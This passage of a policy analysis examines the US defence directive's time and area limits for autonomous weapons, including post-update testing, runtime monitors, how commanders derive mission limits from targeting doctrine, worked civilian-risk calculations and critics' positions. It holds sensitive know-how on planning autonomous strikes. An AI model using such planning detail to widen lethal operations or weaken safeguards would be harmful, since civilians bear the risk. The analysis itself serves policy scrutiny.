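The tests must also identify any new "operating states", which are modes such as searching, attacking or returning home. Suppose an update lets a drone that is returning home switch back to attacking if it detects a valuable target. The timer may still work, but the drone could now attack after its time has run out. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require a new operational test of the whole system when an update changes how the system can switch between states.

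Such changes may be frequent. Section 3 also requires tests to confirm that AI-enabled weapons can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data. This lets engineers fix problems quickly, but old test results may no longer apply after each update. Running 300 live trials after every monthly update would mean 3,600 a year. Testing is even harder for software that keeps learning after deployment because, as the guidebook notes, test results are only a snapshot of its performance.

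Engineers can reduce retesting by keeping the timer and boundary check separate from the rest of the software. The guidebook recommends this kind of separation for safety-critical code, so that changes elsewhere need less testing. Engineers would still have to retest timing, however. If a new target-recognition program took four seconds longer to identify a truck, an attack that used to finish just before the deadline could finish after it, even though the timer hadn't changed.

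A stronger version of the same idea is "runtime assurance", in which a simple, predictable program monitors the more complex software and can override it. To enforce a time and area limit, the monitor would need to track little more than the time, the drone's position and speed, and where any attack would end. It could then force the drone to break off whenever the main software failed to do so. The guidebook states that if the monitor is validated, the rest of the system can be certified on weaker evidence. Testers could then concentrate on a small program that rarely changes, instead of trying to predict everything the AI might do.

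The monitor needs thorough testing of its own, and it may fail along with the software it checks. If both use the same satellite receiver, a false signal could make both place the drone inside its permitted area when it is outside. Testers should check whether the monitor has an independent source of position, and whether it still stops the drone when the main software has the wrong position.

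## How a commander sets time and area for a mission

Testing shows which limits a weapon can keep to, but someone still has to choose the limits for each attack. The Department of Defense's directive gives almost no guidance on how to do this. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Combatant commanders must also include the weapons in their mission planning "as appropriate". The directive does not require a commander to set a time limit or an area before launch, although its clause on time and area limits makes little sense unless somebody does.

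The method comes from targeting doctrine, the armed forces' shared procedure for choosing targets and matching weapons to them. The newest public edition appears to be the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Commanders must follow the doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else. The directive's time and area clause has no such exception, so in an emergency a commander could skip some of the doctrine's steps, but the weapon would still have to keep to the time and area the commander intended.

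A newer edition of the targeting doctrine probably exists. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without publishing it. Under the older rules, a human operator starts each action, but the revision reportedly allows AI to start some steps under a person's supervision. The 2018 edition's overall six-phase procedure seems to have survived, since the Joint Targeting School still teaches it, according to its *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026).

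### From intent to settings

Suppose a commander plans to send supply ships through a strait between 12:00 and 14:00. The enemy has hidden two truck-mounted missile launchers on a coastal plain, about 10 km by 10 km, beside the strait. The commander has a drone that can find and attack launchers without further help from its operator.

The first phase of the targeting cycle covers the commander's objectives, guidance and intent. Doctrine defines intent as "a clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose", together with the result the commander wants. Here the purpose is to get the ships through safely, which doesn't set a time or area limit. The directive's standard for the drone is the time and area the commander intends, so the staff has to turn the purpose into a specific period and boundary.

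Planners can work out the time and area partly from the commander's targeting guidance, which sets priorities, the standard for identifying a target, the actions forces may take against it, and the decisions subordinates may make themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want commanders to explain how much risk they will accept, so that people at the scene can act quickly without misunderstanding them. A planner who knows only that the launchers are important might set a much larger area than one who also knows that the commander will not risk hitting civilian trucks.

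In the next two phases, analysts study the targets, and planners compare weapons and estimate the harm each might do. In the fourth phase, the commander approves a list of targets, and subordinate commanders assign forces to them. In the fifth, the unit flying the drone plans the mission in detail and carries it out. The sixth phase is an assessment of the results. Most of the detail in a time or area limit probably comes from the fourth and fifth phases, when planners have to fit the attack around other friendly operations.

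How much the commander has to decide depends on the type of target. Forces attack a "scheduled" target at a specific time, so a planned strike on a bridge already has a set time and place. They plan an attack on an "on-call" target in advance without setting a time. The launchers are on-call targets because the staff expects them to appear but doesn't know when, so someone has to decide where the drone should search and for how long.

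Rules of engagement are orders about when, and within what limits, American forces may start or continue fighting. They might allow attacks on launchers but not on other military vehicles, or forbid attacks close to a border. A commander who needs more freedom can ask a higher headquarters for it, but an operator can't get it by entering a larger area into the weapon.

The staff judge advocate, the command's lawyer, advises on the rules of engagement and the law of war. In an ordinary strike, the lawyer can consider one target in one place, but the drone might attack anywhere in the plain at any time before 14:00. The lawyer should therefore also consider the worst place and time, such as the road outside a school as pupils leave. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. To avoid such harm, the staff could exclude the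 ground around the school, end the mission before lessons finish or use another weapon. If the expected collateral damage exceeds the combatant command's criteria, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the president.

Other commanders' boundaries can also limit a mission's time and area. Land and maritime commanders coordinate movement and attacks within their own areas of operations, and the air commander has to plan attacks there with them. They use fire support coordination measures, which are lines and zones that permit, restrict or forbid attacks. Suppose a land commander's patrol is due to enter the eastern 2 km of the plain at 13:30. The staff could exclude that strip, leaving 80 square kilometres, or end the whole mission half an hour early. A drone that accepted a separate deadline for each zone could search the strip until 13:30 and the rest until 14:00. If the drone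 accepts only one deadline, the staff might ask the land commander to delay the patrol until the drone has finished.

The drone also needs airspace. Its route to the plain may cross the paths of helicopters or artillery shells, so air controllers might reserve a corridor or a band of altitudes for it. They should keep the return route open for some time after 14:00. Otherwise the drone would have to stop searching before the time limit in the order so that it could get home.

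If the land commander agrees to delay the patrol, the drone's settings might look like this:

| Source | Decision | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | Protect the ships while they pass | Attacks only from 12:00 to 14:00 |
| Intelligence | Launchers are in the coastal plain | Box 10 km by 10 km |
| Rules of engagement | Attack launchers only | Target type |
| Legal advice | Keep attacks away from the school | Exclusion zone around it |
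| Land commander | Patrol waits until the drone has finished | No extension past 14:00 |
| Airspace control | Keep clear of other aircraft | Route and altitude |

Doctrine also sets out steps for targets that appear during an operation: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the "target" step, people confirm that the target fits the commander's guidance, check it against the law and other restrictions, and approve the attack. A drone that selects its own target skips this step unless it contacts its operator. The staff therefore has to do as many of these checks as it can before launch, for the whole area and period that the limits allow, and has less to check if the area is smaller and the period shorter.

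The operator then enters the settings. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the people carrying out an order to attack must receive and understand it. The directive requires that trained operators can readily understand the controls, including which actions are theirs and which are the weapon's. It doesn't require a second person to compare the settings with the order, though a careful unit would surely do this.

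Software might also propose the time and area, and the directive doesn't clearly cover such software. The House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The directive already covers a weapon's ability to keep to a set time and area, and the bill could extend it to how those limits are chosen.

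### What makes a limit too long or too wide

Older intelligence calls for a larger area. A launcher that can drive at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 13 km of where it was seen 20 minutes ago, a circle of roughly 560 square kilometres. If the sighting is only five minutes old, the circle is about 35 square kilometres. Roads and hills would reduce both figures, but getting the report to the drone's crew in a quarter of the time still cuts the possible area by a factor of 16. Better reconnaissance may therefore do more to keep the area small than any change to the drone.

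Intelligence also continues to age after launch. Doctrine recommends comparing the age of information with a target's "dwell time", the period it is likely to stay in one place. If launchers usually stay put for 45 minutes and the sighting is 20 minutes old when the drone arrives, the launcher is likely to move about 25 minutes later. After that, the drone may be searching a place where there are only civilians. The two-hour mission in the plain makes sense only because intelligence suggests that the launchers are staying within the plain.

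A related measure is how long a target remains identifiable as a threat. A launcher might be unmistakable for the ten minutes its missile is raised, then look like any other long truck. The commander could let the drone attack only while the missile is up. This might reduce mistakes more than a shorter mission would, but the drone would have very little time to reach the launcher before the missile was fired.

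Civilians move as well. Suppose reconnaissance at noon shows no people in the plain or within 2 km of its edge. That check is useful for about 24 minutes if everyone outside the checked area is on foot, because someone walking at 5 km/h would need that long to reach the box. If there is an open road, it is useful for only about two minutes, because a car could cover the distance at 60 km/h.

Instead of shrinking the area, commanders can sometimes warn civilians to stay out of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a September 2003 operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan, where teams used posters and radio broadcasts to reach local people. The broadcasts told friendly civilians to avoid the area, and an AC-130 gunship later attacked Taliban fighters outside a remote village. Such a warning can also alert the enemy, and the doctrine doesn't require one when an attack depends on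 surprise. A commander also can't assume that everyone has heard the warning.

The last consideration is whether the drone will have a working link. If the operator can watch each attack develop and stop a bad one, the commander can reasonably allow a longer search. If jamming is likely, the commander's original decision has to remain sound for the whole mission. Hills may also block the link in one part of the plain, so the commander could exclude that part. If the drone supports it, the commander could also let it attack without approval for the first 30 minutes and require the operator's approval after that. A drone that lost its link would then be unable to attack based on the oldest information.

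The tightest limit is not always best, because the commander has to weigh the risk of a mistaken attack against the risk of stopping the drone too early. A drone that stops after 20 minutes could leave the ships unprotected for the other 100, and a missile might kill far more people in that time than a mistaken attack on a truck would.

### An example with look-alikes

Suppose two civilian trucks that look like launchers are on the plain when the mission begins, and three more enter each hour. Over two hours, the drone encounters the first two and six new ones, or eight in total. If it mistakes 1% of look-alikes for launchers, it would wrongly attack an average of 8 × 0.01, or 0.08, trucks per mission, which is about eight trucks in 100 similar missions.

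A box 20 km by 20 km has four times the area, so at the same density it holds eight look-alikes at the start. Its perimeter is twice as long. If arrivals rise in proportion, six trucks enter each hour, or 12 over two hours. The drone meets 20 look-alikes in total, and the expected number of wrong engagements rises to 0.20.

For a square box with sides of *s* kilometres and a mission of *t* hours, the number of look-alikes is:

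0.02*s*² + 0.3*st*

The first term is the number of trucks there at the start, which depends only on area. The second is the number that arrive, which depends on both the perimeter and the time. Multiplying the total by 0.01 gives these results:

| Box | Duration | There at the start | Arrive later | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km by 10 km | 2 hours | 2 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 20 km by 20 km | 2 hours | 8 | 12 | 0.20 |
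| 10 km by 10 km | 30 minutes | 2 | 1.5 | 0.035 |
| 5 km by 5 km | 2 hours | 0.5 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 20 km by 20 km | 30 minutes | 8 | 3 | 0.11 |

Cutting the original two-hour mission by three-quarters, to 30 minutes, reduces the risk by only a little more than half, because two of the trucks were already there. Even an almost instant search of the whole plain would leave an expected 0.02 wrong engagements. A short time limit can't fully make up for a large area, since 30 minutes in the larger box is riskier than two hours in the original one.

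A 5 km box for two hours carries the same risk as the 10 km box for 30 minutes. The smaller box is better if intelligence shows roughly where the launchers are, and the shorter period is better if it shows when they will come out to fire.

The calculation assumes that the drone examines every look-alike exactly once, but it may not. If it flies at 100 km/h and its sensor covers a strip 1 km wide, it can search at most 200 square kilometres in two hours, half of the larger box. It would then probably encounter fewer than 20 look-alikes, but it might also miss the launchers.

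A drone could also examine the same truck repeatedly, with a new chance of a mistake each time. This adds risk if the commander replaces one two-hour mission with four 30-minute missions over the same plain. If trucks leave as fast as they arrive, each short mission starts with two look-alikes and meets an average of 3.5 in total. The four missions involve 14 examinations and an expected 0.14 wrong engagements, compared with 0.08 for the single mission. Shorter missions reduce the total risk only if the crew uses the breaks to prevent mistakes, such as by marking harmless trucks or calling off the search when a road gets busy.

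The example also treats each mistake as independent. The drone might recognise most trucks perfectly but mistake nearly every crane truck for a launcher. Its average error rate could still be 1%, with few mistakes on most missions but many on a mission near a building site. The rate may also change with rain, darkness or an enemy's decoys. As with the limits themselves, confirming a rate below about 1% would take about 300 error-free trials.

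If the drone carries one warhead and destroys itself, it can attack only one wrong truck. Its chance of doing so is about 7.7% with eight look-alikes and 18.2% with 20, slightly below the expected numbers in the table. The chance is lower still if it finds a real launcher first.

The calculation's biggest omission is the value of each outcome. It counts hitting an empty, parked truck and hitting a truck carrying ten workers as the same mistake, and it leaves out both bystanders and the chance of destroying a launcher and protecting the ships. The Joint Chiefs of Staff don't allow anyone to decide whether to authorise a strike that might harm civilians based on a number alone. The calculation is more useful for comparing limits than for showing that 0.08 is acceptable. On these assumptions, the larger box carries two and a half times the risk, and a commander considering it can ask whether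 it adds enough protection for the ships.

### When the mission needs wider limits

A drone's software may accept settings that its commander isn't allowed to use. The Department of Defense requires combatant commanders to use a weapon consistently with its design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine, tactics and approval. Suppose a drone has fuel for five hours and its software accepts missions of up to four hours. Testers flew it for no more than three hours, and officials approved it for up to two. The commander should treat two hours as the maximum, because a longer mission would exceed the approval even if the drone worked properly.

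The same rule applies to places and training. A crew that has practised only with a working link isn't ready for a mission in which the drone will be out of contact for an hour.

To follow this rule, commanders need to know what testers and officials decided. The military departments must train operators and commanders in what a weapon's autonomy can and can't do, and certify that operators have had training. But the directive doesn't require anyone to tell the unit the terms of the approval. If the drone's manual lists only the four-hour software maximum, a commander could break the two-hour limit without realising it. The simplest remedy would be to put the approved maximum in the manual, or to make the software reject anything longer.

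If the mission needs more time or space but stays within those terms, the commander can issue a new order, for example to extend a one-hour mission to two hours. The staff should repeat the relevant checks first, since the extra hour might overlap with the patrol or the end of the school day.

Setting limits is harder when a mission needs more time or area than the weapon's approval allows. Suppose the ships are running an hour late and the drone reaches its two-hour maximum at 14:00. The commander could hold the ships back or send an aircraft whose crew selects each target. Launching a second drone with fresh intelligence and its own two-hour limit might also comply, if the approval covers repeated missions and the patrol can wait longer. Launching it with the old intelligence would meet the terms of the approval but defeat much of the purpose of a time limit.

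Dividing a large area among several drones creates a similar problem. Four drones could cover a 20 km by 20 km area, each in its own 10 km by 10 km box. Each would meet eight look-alikes in two hours, for a total of 32 examinations and an expected 0.32 wrong engagements. A single drone able to search the whole area would have an expected 0.20. The total is higher with four because a truck that drives from one box into the next faces a second drone, which may misidentify it even if the first didn't. Sharing information between the drones could reduce the added risk. The clause applies to each weapon and doesn't limit how many a commander sends, so the staff has to add up the risk for the whole operation.

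If the need is lasting, combatant commanders can report the gap through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A military department could then modify the drone, test it again and, if the change is substantial enough, send it back for senior review. This process is unlikely to finish in time to help a commander whose ships are already in the strait.

An exempt weapon needs specific approval before it is "employed or modified" in a way that takes it outside its exemption. The word "employed" matters because a commander can change how a weapon works in practice without changing its software. Just Security notes that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If a crew normally selects each target for such a drone, ordering the drone to search the plain and select its own targets would take it outside its exemption, even for ten minutes in a very small area. The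 commander would need the same senior approval as for any other autonomous weapon that requires review, however tight the time and area limits.

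## Whether limits set in advance preserve human judgment

A commander who sends a drone to hunt for missile launchers on a coastal plain until 14:00 has decided what it may attack, where and for how long. If the drone selects a truck at 13:10, nobody has decided to attack that particular truck. Whether people made the decision to use force depends on how much the commander's choices settled in advance.

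### The case for deciding in advance

The US government holds that people can exercise judgment when they authorise a weapon and set its limits. In its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, it argued that the key issue is whether machines carry out what commanders and operators intend. Sensors and computers let people set "when, where, and how" to use force without manually controlling the weapon all the time.

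The paper separates judgment from control. An operator could control every part of a weapon but use very little judgment, pressing the button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Automation can also take control away from people and still do what they want, as when a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and hands it back to the pilot. The example is only partly helpful for weapons, because pilots almost never want to hit the ground, whereas a commander may want to destroy one truck and spare the next.

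The point about reflexive approval has better support. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. Operators often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike, and the system had a reported error rate of 10%. An operator who approved everything at that pace would authorise 180 strikes an hour, about 18 of them on the wrong people. Although a person approved every target, a commander who spends an afternoon planning one drone mission might exercise more judgment. *Human Responsibility Retained* acknowledges that Israel's rules differed markedly from American doctrine, but American operations can move quickly too. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, an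 average of one every 86 seconds, though many teams may have shared the work.

The government also argues that no single level of human involvement suits every mission. A defence against drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition in a city. The Lieber Institute reports that at the UN talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. "Good faith" describes a commander's state of mind, so it would be even harder for an outsider to check than "appropriate".

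How much a commander decides in advance depends on what is inside the boundary. If the area is a plain with farms and civilian trucks rather than an enemy headquarters complex, the drone has to tell a launcher from a truck, a judgment a pilot might otherwise have made. The United States denies that this delegates decisions to machines, arguing that the software carries out its users' intentions. That is a fair description of an attack on a real launcher, but if the drone mistakes a crane truck for one, nobody intended to hit the truck or had a chance to notice the mistake.

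The government responds that people remain responsible for the result. It regards machines as tools rather than "intervening moral agents", and holds commanders and operators accountable for how they use them. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). But a commander can be responsible for an attack without having considered the facts that made it wrong. Accountability gives commanders a reason to use good judgment before launch, but it doesn't make up for a lack of human judgment after launch.

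A weapon that meets the clause therefore lets people decide whether to start using force and within what bounds, but not necessarily whether to attack each target.

### The claim that a human is "in the loop"

In 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that the directive keeps a human operator "in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons and never uses the phrase. It also conflicts with the United States' 2018 statement at the UN that the directive reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting.

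A senator who hears "in the loop" may picture a person approving each strike. The government's position is that a person doesn't always need to approve each one, which is easier to defend than the official's version because it matches the policy.

The Lieber Institute's article also overstates what the directive requires, though by less. It describes the directive as requiring, in practice, that commanders and operators be able to intervene in a system and override it when necessary. The directive defines operator-supervised weapons by this ability. All the weapons it covers must have clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate their functions, and those with AI must allow people to disengage or deactivate them if they behave in unintended ways. Neither rule clearly requires a way to recall a drone that is in flight and working as intended.

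### What the critics want instead

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons and warned that it could make developing them easier. One of their main complaints is that the directive relies on "judgment" rather than "control". They argue that control includes both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A commander who learns that a school bus has entered the plain but can't contact the drone can't act on their judgment.

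The 2023 revision removed several references to "control". Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon official said this was for technical accuracy and because people had asked how control differed from judgment. The deleted 2012 phrase that Human Rights Watch quotes was about losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties", such as hackers. The 2023 text still requires protection against their interference, so this deletion matters less than the criticism suggests.

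The two groups want governments to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", as well as autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal only with meaningful human control. Time and area limits could contribute to that control, but a drone that hunted individual soldiers would be illegal under their proposal even if it searched one field for five minutes, while officials could approve it under the directive.

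The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, takes a similar position. Its *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) called for human control over weapons and the use of force on legal and ethical grounds. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on how long, over what area and at what scale they operate, what they target, and the situations in which forces use them. It also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons and intervene in time.

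The ICRC's proposed limits on duration and area closely resemble those in the clause, and neither specifies a number of hours or square kilometres. But the ICRC wanted the limits to be tight enough for people to exercise judgment and control over a specific attack, whereas the clause requires only that the limits match what commanders and operators intend. The clause also has no explicit limit on scale, although a commander's limit on the number of drones might count as an "operational constraint".

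### When the facts change after launch

Critics can object that a commander judges the facts as they were before launch. If families return to the plain at 13:00, it is no longer empty, as it was when the commander approved the attack.

The best reply is that every weapon with a flight time has this problem. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and the law of war doesn't require commanders to know the future. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) interprets the law to mean that investigators should judge a decision by the information available at the time. It also lists monitoring the weapon and making it deactivate itself among the precautions forces may need to take. A time limit also restricts how far ahead the commander has to predict.

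This answers the objection only for short attacks. A gunner chooses where a shell will land and has to predict what will be there over the next minute or so at most. A commander who releases a drone for two hours has to predict who will be anywhere on the plain during that time. Judging the commander by what was known at noon avoids hindsight but does not make the families safer.

According to the ICRC (2019), a human supervisor needs enough time to intervene and a communication link or physical controls to do it with. Even then, it warned, supervision is "not a panacea", because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, may not know what is happening around the weapon, and may feel less responsible for what it does. A drone that stops after 20 minutes could therefore be safer than one that searches all day while a tired operator watches. This supports having the clause, although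 the clause doesn't require the limit to be 20 minutes.

### The department as its own judge

The Defense Department writes the standard, tests the weapons, sets the limits for each mission and investigates when something goes wrong. The standard requires time and area limits to match what the department's own people intend, so a commander who wants a drone to search a whole province for a day can comply by stating that intention.

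The government can reply that armies usually enforce their own rules, and that "its own people" include testers and lawyers who are separate from the commanders who order attacks. Congress can also ask questions. The United States lists a clear chain of command, military discipline, incident reports and investigations among the practices that keep people accountable. An outside inspector would also need access to secret plans to know what a commander intended.

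These checks are more likely to catch a drone that exceeds its limits than limits that were set too wide. Lawyers can object to an area full of civilians, but the clause gives them no separate ground for objecting to a long search. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the department is. At a January 2023 briefing, an official told civil society groups that the department was "constantly having conversations" about how weapons fell under the directive, but Human Rights Watch reports that he wouldn't comment on individual weapons.

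The department can also change its requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* claimed that a January memo on AI had "apparently removed" that requirement.

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name for itself. The public part, six pages long, mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment. Its section on "Responsible AI" rejects AI models with "ideological 'tuning'" and requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", but does not address who selects targets.

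Later events also suggest that the requirement remained in effect. American diplomats repeated it in Geneva in March, and in June First Amendment Watch described the 2023 directive, including its wording on human judgment, as current. The memo has a classified annex, but we can only guess whether it contains anything relevant.

Human Rights Watch was right to worry about the memo, though, because other parts of it could weaken the time and area limits. It creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can "waive non-statutory requirements". Read literally, this includes the directive, which is policy rather than law. The board's power would then be much broader than the directive's own waiver, which covers only senior review. On a narrower reading, Hegseth meant routine obstacles to adopting AI and wouldn't have overridden a major weapons policy without naming it. There seems to be no public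 record of the board waiving any part of the directive.

The memo also lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials could weaken the time and area clause, without changing its wording, by accepting less evidence as "sufficient confidence". The memo's goal of deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release would add to the pressure to do so if weapons used those models, since testers would have little time to check whether an update had changed how a drone behaved at its boundary.

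The memo orders the Pentagon's AI office to make existing AI policy consistent with it. It is unclear whether this order applies to the directive, because the directive comes from the policy office and also covers weapons without AI.

### No outside ceiling

Critics want a limit set by treaty partly because the defence secretary couldn't remove it with a memo. No treaty in force sets a maximum search time or area for autonomous weapons in general. Under the directive, a commander could intend a month-long search and still comply, if the weapon's approval and the law of war allowed it.

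The United States replies that new international standards might be obsolete soon after countries agree on them. In ten years, a weapon that would be indiscriminate with today's technology might spare more civilians than the alternatives. According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates also argue that fixed standards would hold back forces whose enemies ignore those standards.

The government can also point to a limit in the law of war, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. The United States says that commanders estimating that harm should consider whether civilians will be in the area "during the time when the weapon system is expected to be operating". A longer search over a larger area therefore requires more information about civilians. A commander might be able to justify a search of several days in an empty stretch of ocean, while even ten minutes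 could be too long in a town.

This is a better answer than the argument about obsolescence because it explains why one number for all weapons would be a mistake. But governments could set different ceilings for different places, such as a longer one at sea than in towns, and revise them every few years. Legal limits on excessive harm also leave much to the commander's estimate, so two competent commanders could set very different time limits based on the same reconnaissance.

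The disagreement is narrower than it appears. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, in which the United States takes part, said in a 2023 report that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of these weapons' operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A 2022 working paper for the same talks, CCW GGE (2022), had proposed limits on duration, geographical scope and scale in almost the same words as the ICRC. The United States has also supported some prohibitions, as long as they are based on existing law, and in 2023 it submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* on that basis with Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom.

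Countries still disagree about whether to accept new, binding rules. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, most could agree by 2022 that one way forward was to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but a handful opposed it. In March 2026, more than 70 countries supported a binding standard of human control or judgment. The experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that no part of it has consensus until all of it does.

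The lack of a maximum time or area matters more when the weapons are exported. The directive allows sales of autonomous weapons under existing procedures, and Human Rights Watch notes that the United States loses exclusive control over weapons it sells. A buyer would get any timer or boundary check built into a drone, but not American doctrine on choosing a time and area. Its commanders could use the longest time and largest area the drone allows on every mission.

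### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If important facts on a battlefield rarely change within an hour, a one-hour limit preserves most of the commander's judgment. Suppose these changes, such as a ceasefire or families returning home, occur randomly at a steady average rate. The chance of at least one during a mission of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average number of hours between changes.

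| Average time between important changes | 20-minute mission | 2-hour mission | 24-hour mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8% | 39% | 99.8% |
| 1 day | 1.4% | 8% | 63% |
| 10 days | 0.1% | 0.8% | 10% |

A two-hour mission where the facts change about once a day carries the same risk of outdated human judgment as a 20-minute mission where they change every four hours. A day-long mission is hard to defend in either setting unless someone can update or recall the weapon, but it might be reasonable in a desert where little changes for ten days at a time.

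No published measurements of these rates seem to exist for real battlefields. Individual cases show that outdated information can lead to deaths, but not how fast information goes out of date. Early in the war in Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military facility, according to NOTUS. A time limit on the weapon wouldn't have helped, because the information was already wrong before launch. The strike is better evidence for checking intelligence than for shortening missions. A person approving the target from the same data could have made the same mistake.

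There is also little public evidence on whether commanders set tight limits, and no public source appears to give the time and area that an American commander set for an autonomous attack. Older weapons that search for a category of target, such as the HARM missile and SMArt 155 artillery shells, can't stay in the air for long, so their years of acceptance are weak evidence of how commanders would limit a drone that could search all day. The department could release typical mission lengths for older operations without naming the weapons or places, which would help to show whether the ICRC's concern is mostly theoretical.

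Records of breaches would be the most useful evidence, because they would show how often weapons exceed the limits people set. The Department of Defense requires the military departments to collect data after a weapon enters service, as the testing director instructs, and to monitor for changes that call for more testing. The directive doesn't explicitly require anyone to report each breach of a time or area limit, or to publish the totals. The United States (2019) suggested that autonomous technology could make incidents easier to investigate, and a drone that logs its position and time would be one example.

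Learning from failures has some precedent. The United States has cited studies of Patriot missiles shooting down friendly aircraft, which found that operator error was often to blame and that better training could prevent these accidents. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, drew on recent American operations to argue that the UN talks should focus on outcomes rather than on processes such as human control. A focus on outcomes would suit the American position well, but outsiders can't judge outcomes without knowing how often weapons attack the wrong target.

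The reporting practices that the United States recommends could miss many breaches of time and area limits. They call for reports and investigations of incidents "involving potential violations" of the law, but the United States also says that unintended harm from accidents or equipment malfunctions is not in itself a violation. If a drone's timer failed and it destroyed an enemy truck an hour after its deadline, the attack might still be lawful. Nobody would then have to report it under those practices, even though the same fault could kill civilians on the next mission. The Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons, but this would help here only if "incident" included a missed deadline that hurt nobody.
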